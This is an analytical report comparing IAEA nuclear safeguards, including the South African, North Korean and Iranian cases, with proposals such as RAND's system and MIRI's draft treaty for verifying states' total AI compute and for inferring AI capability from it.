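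product = feed × (feed's uranium-235 share − tails' share) ÷ (product's share − tails' share)

Suppose a plant used 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, to make a product that is 90% uranium-235. If its tails contained 0.45%, it made about 291 kg of product. If they contained 0.40%, it made about 347 kg. Misstating the tails by 0.05 percentage points could therefore hide 56 kg, enough for two of the IAEA's significant quantities. The tails usually stay in storage, so inspectors can measure them instead of relying only on the operator's logs.

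In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA then examined the weapons program as well. By September, it had concluded that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have produced, within the uncertainty of the old data. But it did not draw the broader conclusion until about 2010, nearly two decades after the safeguards agreement took effect. South Africa accepted the Additional Protocol only in 2002, so not all of the delay was due to the difficulty of the evidence.

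North Korea's declaration failed a similar test much faster. In 1992, the country told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, and had done so only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples at its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and used the plutonium's radioactive decay to check this account.

Half of any plutonium-241, one form of plutonium, decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was reprocessed. The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If all the plutonium came from one operation, samples taken at the same time should give the same age. The results from North Korea instead pointed to several operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also didn't match the product that North Korea had shown inspectors.

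These results showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms. In February 1993, the IAEA requested a special inspection of two sites that appeared from satellite images to hold reprocessing waste. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the treaty.

South Africa's cooperation made a large difference. South Africa and North Korea had both produced weapons material before inspectors arrived, but only South Africa let them follow up on discrepancies. The IAEA could tell from samples alone that North Korea's declaration was false, but it couldn't work out what a correct declaration would be.

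### What happens when inspectors lose access

Iran shows how quickly a well-measured stock can become uncertain. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for not cooperating fully over undeclared material and activities. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and the visit never took place.

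The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June. An agreement in September 2025 on how to resume inspections lasted until November, when Iran declared it void (Tabnak, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). Another war began in February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power plant, but not the facilities that matter most for making a bomb.

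The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. At 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Nobody outside Iran can now verify how much remains or where it is. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States noted in a joint statement, published as the FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the IAEA could not draw a conclusion about this material for 2025.

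By November 2026, the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This is not a finding that Iran diverted uranium. The uranium could be buried under a damaged building, in storage or on its way to a secret plant, and inspectors can't tell which from their 2025 records. The Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, so lost access can have serious consequences even without proof of diversion.

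Inspectors won't be able to reach the conclusion again as soon as they regain access. They will first have to find and measure the remaining stock, then work out what happened to anything that is missing. Military strikes make this harder because they can destroy records and scatter material. Even an honest state may then be unable to explain a discrepancy, and a dishonest one can use the damage as a plausible excuse.

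### How separate pieces of evidence combine

Suppose the IAEA has three ways to detect a secret program. Inspections would detect it 50% of the time, satellite images 40% and trade records 30%. If these chances are independent, the probability that all three miss it is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21

Together, they have a 79% chance of detecting the program.

Inspectors' confidence after finding nothing also depends on how suspicious they were beforehand. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar states have secret programs, so the prior suspicion is 10%. The three methods detect 79 of the programs and miss 21. If there are no false alarms, they also find nothing in the 900 states without programs. Of the 921 states with no sign of a program, 21, or about 2.3%, have one.

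If half of the 1,000 states had secret programs, the same clean result would still leave about a 17% chance that a state had one. Governments that started with very different suspicions could therefore agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about whether a state has a secret program.

False alarms matter more when inspectors do find something. If one in ten honest states produced a misleading signal, inspectors would flag 90 honest states along with the 79 guilty ones, so a flagged state would be slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

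The assumption of independence is usually too optimistic. A state that hides its work in an ordinary building may go undetected by both satellites and inspectors, who won't know where to go. Suppose 50 of the 100 secret programs are well hidden and 50 are not. The three methods have chances of 20%, 10% and 5% of detecting a well-hidden program, and 80%, 70% and 55% of detecting one of the others. Each method's average chance is the same as before, but together they now detect only 64 of the 100.

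| How the methods overlap | Programs detected out of 100 | Suspicion after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 79 | 2.3% |
| Half the programs are well hidden from all three | 64 | 3.8% |
| Satellites and trade records detect only what inspections would | 50 | 5.3% |

Dependence does even more damage when inspectors repeat the same checks. If the methods and years were independent, a second year without findings would lower the suspicion from 2.3% to 0.5%. If well-hidden programs stayed well hidden, the suspicion would fall only from 3.8% to 2.5%, because nearly all the programs that went undetected in the first year are ones the methods are bad at finding. A long record of clean inspections can therefore be much less reassuring than it looks, as Iraq's was.

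Losing a method has a similar effect. Without inspections, the other two methods together would detect 58% of programs if they were independent, and finding nothing would leave about a 4.5% chance that the state has a program. More satellite images would not fully make up for the lost inspections if the state had already moved its work indoors.

Inspectors can have a better chance of detecting hidden activity with methods that cover each other's gaps than with methods whose failures are independent. For example, trade records might reveal centrifuge parts that satellites missed because they were in an ordinary building. For the same reason, it helps to check a cloud provider's reports against chip makers' sales records.

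### Disputes over judgment and equal treatment

The state-level approach gives the IAEA more discretion than a fixed list of inspections, and some governments objected. Russia, the most prominent critic, argued that the approach could make safeguards subjective and political, particularly if the agency relied on information from foreign intelligence services. Other governments asked whether states with similar nuclear activities would face different inspections.

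The IAEA published *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) because its member states had asked for an explanation. They raised more questions that September, and the agency held six technical meetings with them before issuing a longer reply in August 2014. The following month, Brazil drew on those discussions to propose adding a paragraph to a General Conference resolution, according to an IAEA meeting record (2014).

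In its 2014 reply, the IAEA said it analyzed what a state could do, without judging the state's intentions, and that the agency's six factors were objective and formed a complete list. States with the same type of agreement would face the same objectives and procedures, though the inspections could differ. The approach would give the agency no new powers, and the agency would consult each state about inspections on its territory. Specialists would review outside information rigorously and ask the state about it where appropriate.

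The Vienna Group of Ten, which includes Australia, Canada and several European countries, welcomed the approach and urged all members to support it.

The IAEA's reply is convincing on why inspections should differ between states. A country with an enrichment plant has routes to a bomb that a country with only a hospital's supply of nuclear material does not, so identical inspections would be wasteful. The reply is less convincing on objectivity. The number of reactors is a matter of fact, but assessing a state's cooperation and deciding whether an unexplained finding amounts to a concern both take judgment. A fixed list limits which factors the agency may consider, but not how much weight it gives each one.

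Publishing the analysis for every state would make unequal treatment easier to detect, but it would also show a potential cheater which routes inspectors watch least. The IAEA does not publish its plans for individual states and relies on standard procedures and internal oversight to limit bias. Governments that distrust the agency have to accept much of this without being able to check it.

The largest inequality is that the safeguards agreements with the five recognized nuclear-weapon states cover only material in selected facilities, so the IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion for any of them. The five include the United States and China, the two countries with the most AI compute, so the most developed system for verifying a whole state has never been applied in full to either.

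## Proposals for verifying a state's total AI compute

An international limit on AI would achieve little unless it covered the United States and China. Three proposals describe how the two countries could check each other's AI compute. Scher and Thiergart catalog the available mechanisms, and Baker and colleagues, most of them at the US think tank RAND, combine similar mechanisms into a system meant to cover a whole state. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go furthest and draft a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, and want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe to do so.

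### Four claims about a whole state

In the RAND system, a state declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it used them for. An outside verifier then tests four claims:

- The declared jobs are what the state says they are.
- Those jobs follow the rules.
- The declared clusters ran no other large jobs.
- The state has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

If all four are true, the state can't have broken the rules on a large scale. Baker and colleagues developed the list from a framework that the IAEA uses.

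A state that cheats will choose whichever claim is easiest to fake. If the verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false job report but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, the state will hide a cluster, and better checks on job reports won't help. A state could also combine a small hidden cluster with some unreported work at a declared one, keeping each violation below the verifier's threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each check, for example by half, to allow for such combinations.

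The proposal defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. At 40% utilization, 2,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The system might not detect smaller uses, because sampling and sensors are too imprecise and closer monitoring would intrude on many more people.

### Six layers of evidence

The verifier would test these claims using six kinds of evidence, which Baker and colleagues call layers. They designed each layer to cover all four claims, so that if one layer failed, the others would still work.

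| Layer | How it works | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip signs a record of every job it runs | Early versions exist but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data that chips exchange, for comparison with the declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and other sensors show whether the declared jobs account for all the work done | Owners could add them to existing chips, but the analysis has unsolved problems |
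| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations to the verifier | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | The verifier questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use for other purposes |

Features built into chips would give the most complete view of what the chips do, but they are the hardest to trust. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, so the owner might have to replace it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

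They don't estimate the cost of the whole system. Precise measurements might require a sensor or tap for every chip, or millions of devices, but one per rack would be enough if the verifier accepted larger errors. Research funding was tiny by comparison. Funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and announced another $2–10 million in 2025 for this and similar hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one such device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips.

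The layers that rely on people are cheaper, and their strength depends on how many people know about a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 carefully chosen people, it would be 18%. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

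The six layers probably provide less protection than six independent layers would. A state that used a small, loyal, isolated team would weaken the whistleblower programs, the interviews and much of the intelligence work at once. The technical layers also share a weakness against hidden clusters. Sensors and taps can't measure a building that the verifier doesn't know about, so the verifier would have to track chips from the factory or ensure that they can't run without permission. Neither method covers older chips until someone finds them.

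### The draft treaty's limits and chip register

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, anywhere in the world, need advance approval from both US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. For models that exist when the treaty takes effect, the limit on further training is 10^23 operations. Several models that predate the draft would have exceeded the 10^24 limit, including China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

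Even a few chips matter under limits this low. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, at 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers, reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. They would therefore require states to keep any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast interconnections or work together over a network. Sixteen H100s have a capacity of about 253,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold in the US rule of November 2026.

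Each state would have to submit a register of these groups within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and any serial numbers available. To compile it, national authorities would order owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors. Foreign inspectors would check samples of these records.

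Scher and colleagues argue that sales records can help expose secret government projects, since those projects probably bought their chips through ordinary suppliers at some point. But the records are much less useful for smuggled chips, because the last recorded buyer is not the current owner.

The draft expects large clusters to be much easier to find than small ones:

| Capacity in H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | When the draft expects registration | Usefulness of satellite images |
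|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 | High |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | None |
| 16 | 2 years | Second year | None |

The last row conflicts with the treaty's 120-day deadline. The rows for 100 and 1,000 H100s are more worrying because clusters of that size are hard to see from above but could complete a banned run in 12 days to four months. The draft therefore relies on inspections, interviews and informants to find them.

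### Concentrating chips in fewer places

The treaty would let large data centers stay where they are and remain privately owned, provided inspectors could monitor them. Owners of clusters with a capacity below about 1,000 H100s would have to move their chips into a limited number of shared facilities and use them remotely. Inspectors would have to be able to reach each facility from an international airport within about 12 hours.

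Suppose all five providers in the earlier example were in one country. Each rents 600 H100s to the actor and would have to move those chips if it had no others. If all five moved them to the same building, inspectors would find 3,000 chips in one place, though five companies still owned them. The inspectors could monitor the chips for a banned training run without first working out which customers belonged to the same corporate group. They would still need the customers' names to calculate one actor's total.

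Concentrating compute at fewer sites also makes continuous monitoring practical. With four inspectors per site, monitoring 1,000 sites would take 4,000 inspectors, while monitoring 50 would take 200.

The actor could still split a training run between monitored buildings. If each of five buildings performed 3 × 10^23 operations, each would be below the ban's threshold, but the whole run would total 1.5 × 10^24. Inspectors would have to compare the buildings' records or limit how much data could pass between them. The treaty sends all the records to one technical body, which makes comparing them much easier than if five separate providers held them.

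Small groups of chips outside the monitored facilities are a bigger gap. Eight groups of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about three months if training over the internet were as efficient as training in one building. Internet training isn't that efficient yet, and linking the groups would break the treaty, but inspectors would have little to see. The draft also bans research into methods that would let developers train dangerous models outside monitored facilities.

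Most people would never have to move a chip, because few individuals own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But a university department with three eight-chip servers would have to move them out of its machine room. It would also need permission to sell or relocate the servers, with at least 14 days' notice, and couldn't throw away a broken chip until an official had certified its destruction. Scher and colleagues don't consider remote use an onerous change, because many researchers already rent chips in the cloud. That is reasonable for routine work, but less so for a hospital that keeps patient data on its own premises or a laboratory that needs to modify its hardware.

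The limits on training would affect more people than moving the chips would. Users could keep the AI services they had, but they would not get more capable general-purpose models, and startups could not train them. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Governments could also offer cheap electricity to owners who moved their chips, or buy the chips outright.

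### What each proposal needs

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | MIRI draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hardware | Optional where inspectors have enough access | Needed for three of the six layers | Not needed at first, since inspectors can work on site |
| Access to sites | Extensive at first, less if secure chips can report their own location | Needed to install and check devices | Continuous at every monitored facility |
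| Help from chip makers | Needed to stop smuggling and build in security | Needed for features inside chips and the best network taps | Needed for sales records and monitoring of factories |
| Intelligence | Whistleblowers and interviews add evidence | One of the six layers | Central to finding hidden chips |

Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, whereas remote location checks would need more secure chips. The MIRI draft makes the same substitution on a much larger scale. It cites an estimate that chip security able to withstand a foreign government would take two to five years to develop, and proposes relying on inspectors in the meantime.

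A treaty that took effect next year would therefore depend heavily on inspections and spying, the measures governments are most reluctant to accept. Waiting for better verification devices would make inspections less intrusive, but by then there would be more chips to find.

### Comparing chips with nuclear material

Nuclear inspections depend on several conditions that AI compute only partly meets, including a scarce physical input. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and training a leading AI model currently requires a large number of advanced chips. Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, but the number needed is less stable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 after three years to provide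 the same protection. The draft restricts AI research largely for this reason, whereas nuclear inspectors have never needed limits on research to keep their measurements meaningful.

Verification is also easier when there are few producers. Many countries mine uranium, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need. Inspectors could therefore follow new chips from a handful of factories. But China is developing its own supply chain, so both governments would have to open their factories to inspectors.

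Taiwan's political status complicates access to the most important chip factories. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. China would have to accept an arrangement that didn't treat Taiwan as a state, and Taiwan would have to trust a body that China helped run.

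Physical signatures are useful for detecting only the largest data centers. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and its transmission lines are visible from space. The draft suggests inspecting aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to check that they aren't secretly housing chips. But chips leave no telltale particles, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could put a data center underground, underwater or inside another kind of building.

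AI does worst on the need for a known threshold for danger, because it has no equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantities. Scher and colleagues say they set their limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals whose training thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the lowest threshold in about 18 hours and the highest in 20 years. An inspection system designed for one end of that range would be useless or far too intrusive at the other.

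The last condition is that states consent. Most states accepted nuclear inspections as part of a bargain in which they gave up weapons they didn't have, whereas the United States and China would be restricting a technology in which they lead. Export controls help in one respect because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to agree. The MIRI draft also gives states an incentive to join, because members could buy chips freely and non-members could expect to be refused.

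### Whether a total is informative enough

Two states with the same number of chips can use them very differently. One might run translation services while the other trains a model to attack computer networks. Scholefield and colleagues report a related criticism, that the link between training compute and risk rests on observed trends rather than a scientific law. A verified compute total could therefore give governments false confidence.

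The usual reply is that a state's total compute limits what it can do, however it uses its chips. At their peak 8-bit speed, 10,000 H100s can perform at most about 6.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. If inspectors were sure that a state had no more compute than that, they could rule out a training run of 10^27 operations that year without seeing any of its code.

The reply is sound, but it depends on where the limit is set. The same 10,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in 14 hours, so counting them doesn't show whether the state respected the MIRI draft's ban. A total can be enough to verify a high limit in a country with few chips, but to verify a low limit in the United States or China, inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing.

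Baker and colleagues still prefer to start from compute because electricity has too many uses besides AI, and algorithms and data take up so little space that they are easy to hide. Once inspectors have found the chips, they also know where to ask about the models.

### Sovereignty, military secrets and espionage

Governments could object that the treaty takes too many decisions away from them. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limits for 30 days if a delay would be dangerous. Either the United States or China could then veto the change. Other members could join discussions only by invitation until the United States and China agreed to share power. A French laboratory planning a run of 10^23 operations would need approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and France would have no vote.

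Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who leads in AI and that a smaller council can act faster. That may explain why the United States and China would sign, but other countries have less reason to, apart from access to chips and the threat of sanctions.

The United States and China could also each block challenge inspections on their own territory. A member that suspects another can request one of these short-notice visits to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search anyone who leaves before then. But the council must approve the visit by consensus, and at the start the United States and China are its only members. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation, which would discourage a veto. The treaty would be safer if a state had no vote on inspections of its own sites.

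The limit of 16 H100s would cover many military and intelligence computers used for purposes unrelated to AI. The draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Neither military would be likely to agree without that concession, but it would give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do so, and the other side would know that. Scher and colleagues rely partly on whistleblowers here, but people who work on classified projects face particularly severe punishment for talking.

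Inspectors could also use their access to spy, since checking a training run may require seeing the model, its code and its data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing the analysis on a computer cluster in a room guarded by both sides. The verifier would supply and protect the machines so that the host couldn't falsify the result. The host would control everything that left the room, so that the verifier might learn only whether the run had passed. Both sides would also take apart a random sample of the monitoring devices to look for hidden transmitters.

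The MIRI draft protects secrets less well. Its technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so a third country would be giving its records to two foreign governments. The IAEA already faced complaints that it used information from foreign intelligence services, and the draft's technical body would also send information to foreign governments.

An attacker could use a register of data centers as a list of targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and think deterrence would reduce the risk. But the MIRI draft is designed to make chips easier to disable, by concentrating them and allowing remote shutdown. This would help other countries stop a state that broke the treaty, but it would also make compliant members more vulnerable in an unrelated war.

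The Cold War offers a precedent for limited access. Under a 1987 missile treaty, US and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a missile and X-ray some of them, but couldn't enter the factories. A similar arrangement at a data center would help inspectors notice chips leaving, but would reveal little about what the remaining chips were doing.

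### Talks between the United States and China

In 2024, the United States and China agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't require either country to count its chips or admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt.

They sketch a hypothetical path from there to their treaty. Each government would first track its own chips, publish limited figures and fund research on verification. The two governments would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centers, and warn each other before large training runs. They would test ways to check what the chips were doing only in the next stage.

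The annual reports would be the first step to help much with verification, because each government could compare them with its own satellite images and intelligence. Talks limited to setting up an emergency hotline or exchanging views on AI risk could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but each side would have to estimate the other's total compute from outside.

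## From total compute to capability

Governments want to know an actor's total compute mainly to judge what the actor could do with it. Inferring capability from total compute is less reliable than any of the counts described so far, and the result depends on what a government means by capability.

### Three meanings of capability

"Capability held" can mean the best model an actor has, the number of copies it can run at once, or what it could train within a year. A different compute total is relevant to each.

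| Meaning | Total that bears on it | For the actor with five providers |
|---|---|---|
| Best model it has | Operations performed so far | 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
| Copies it can run at once | Capacity accessible now | 3,000 H100s |
| What it could train within a year | Capacity now, plus chips it expects to gain or lose | About 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP if it keeps all 3,000 |

The number of chips owned matters most for the last row. This actor owns none, so its 3.7 × 10^25 operations depend on five companies renewing their contracts. An actor that owned 3,000 H100s could count on them for the whole year.

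An actor can have a highly capable model without having much compute. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A company that trained such a model and then lost nearly all its chips would still have the model, but it could serve few users and could not train another like it.

### How many copies a stock of chips can run

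The number of copies depends on memory and speed. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they must be in the chips' memory for the model to run. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 13 chips, which in practice means two eight-chip servers. The actor's 3,000 H100s could therefore hold 187 copies.

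Each copy can serve many users at once. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token (a piece of text, usually shorter than a word). Each of those weights takes part in one multiply-and-add step, so a token takes about 74 billion operations. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If they reach 10% of peak speed, the calculation is:

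3,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.10 ÷ (74 × 10^9) ≈ 4 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second for each user, that is about 80,000 simultaneous conversations, or about 430 per copy. The result is proportional to the assumed 10%, so the chips could handle about 24,000 conversations at 3% and 240,000 at 30%. To get a better figure, a regulator would have to time the actor's model on the actor's servers.

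Despite this uncertainty, capacity is a good guide to how two actors compare. According to the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. If OpenAI and the actor with five providers ran DeepSeek-R1 equally efficiently, OpenAI could run about 580 times as many copies.

Better algorithms also let an actor run more copies on the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on falling prices, that better algorithms cut the cost of running open models at a fixed level of performance on a science test by a factor of 3.22 each year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75). If chip time fell at the same rate, the chips that handle the actor's 80,000 conversations could handle roughly 260,000 a year later, with answers of the same quality.

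### From operations to the best model

Inferring an actor's best model from its operations takes several premises:

- The actor put a known share of its operations into training one model.
- More training compute produces a more capable model.
- The compute needed for a given capability stays the same over time.
- The actor's models come from its own training.
- Spending more compute on running a model does not make it more capable.

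The share of compute that goes into one model is usually unknown and can be small. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. If the actor with five providers spent 70% of its operations on experiments, its final training run would have used about 3 × 10^24 operations, far below the upper limit that the total sets.

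There is good evidence that more compute improves capability. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that a company with a tenth as much probably can't make up the difference with more efficient methods. But this conclusion applies to companies' overall compute budgets, and the relationship between compute and capability is much looser for individual models.

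OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text. These methods taught models to reason through problems before answering and reduced the pre-training needed for the same performance roughly tenfold. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

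OpenAI's total compute, however, grew. Its projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more compute to develop once experiments are included. A regulator that tracked only the size of the final run would have seen a decline, so in this case, at least, total compute was the better sign of progress.

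Compute is an even weaker predictor of capability when comparing models from different companies. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
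| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores about the same as Grok 4, which took about 86 times as much compute. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but an error large enough to eliminate that difference in compute is unlikely. Kimi K2.5 is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and GPT-4 is above it, yet Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher. For comparison, the scores of GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.5 differ by 8 points.

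The premise about running a model also fails, because reasoning models often give better answers when they spend longer on a problem. An actor with a mediocre model and many chips may therefore solve problems that the same model could not solve on one server. Barnett notes that if dangerous results required a lot of this extra compute, they might be possible only on large clusters, which a regulator could already be monitoring.

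### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers measure efficiency gains by how much less training compute a given capability needs each year. MIRI treats a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others as standard. That estimate, based on pre-training data from 2012 to 2023, is a gain of about 3 times a year.

A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model capability as

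capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in one generation share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. Using the k from one Llama generation gives a gain of about 4 times a year, using another gives about 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

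MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. The analysis includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. Its forecast for the following year is a drop of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

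MIRI's question is the relevant one for a regulator, because a threshold fails as soon as any actor can reach the same capability with less compute. But MIRI's answer is probably too high for general capability. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and a few unusual models can greatly affect a trend line fitted to a handful of points. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", and offers a guess of a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

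The table shows how each rate would affect a threshold of 10^25 operations. The last column gives the number of H100s that could complete the smaller run in 100 days at 40% utilization. The original run would need 2,925.

| Yearly gain | Same capability after one year (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 325 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 82 |
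| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^22 | 12 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a regulator would have to divide its threshold by nine within two years to keep covering the same capability. Limits on capacity weaken in the same way. An actor with 758 H100s, just above the 12 million TPP in the US rule of November 2026, can perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 100 days. At a gain of 3 times a year, that would be enough to match the capability of today's 10^25-operation run after about 15 months, or after nine months at 6 times a year.

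The bottom rows are the least reliable, because they assume that innovations help small training runs as much as large ones. Some of the most important innovations save more compute at larger scales. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the same research estimates that efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, with changes that depend on scale accounting for a factor of 2,700. That leaves a gain of only about 2.6 times for developers training at small scales.

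If this is right, an actor with 12 chips would gain much less than the table suggests. But the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated to runs 100,000 times larger. They also didn't test improvements in training data, which Epoch AI's author thinks account for much of the recent progress and which might help small runs more.

A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a threshold that once separated the leading models from the rest will gradually include ordinary ones. Lowering it to keep up with efficiency gains would add still more, including models from universities and small companies that can afford 325 chips.

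### Models an actor did not train from scratch

An actor can also acquire capability from someone else's model. In distillation, a developer has a stronger model generate answers and trains a weaker one on them. The regulator's count of the weaker model's training compute would normally leave out the compute used to train the stronger model.

Epoch AI judges that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but not tenfold. Narrow skills take less compute to copy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for each token), the distilled model scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, and 62% on a harder science test, against R1's 72%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on the science test.

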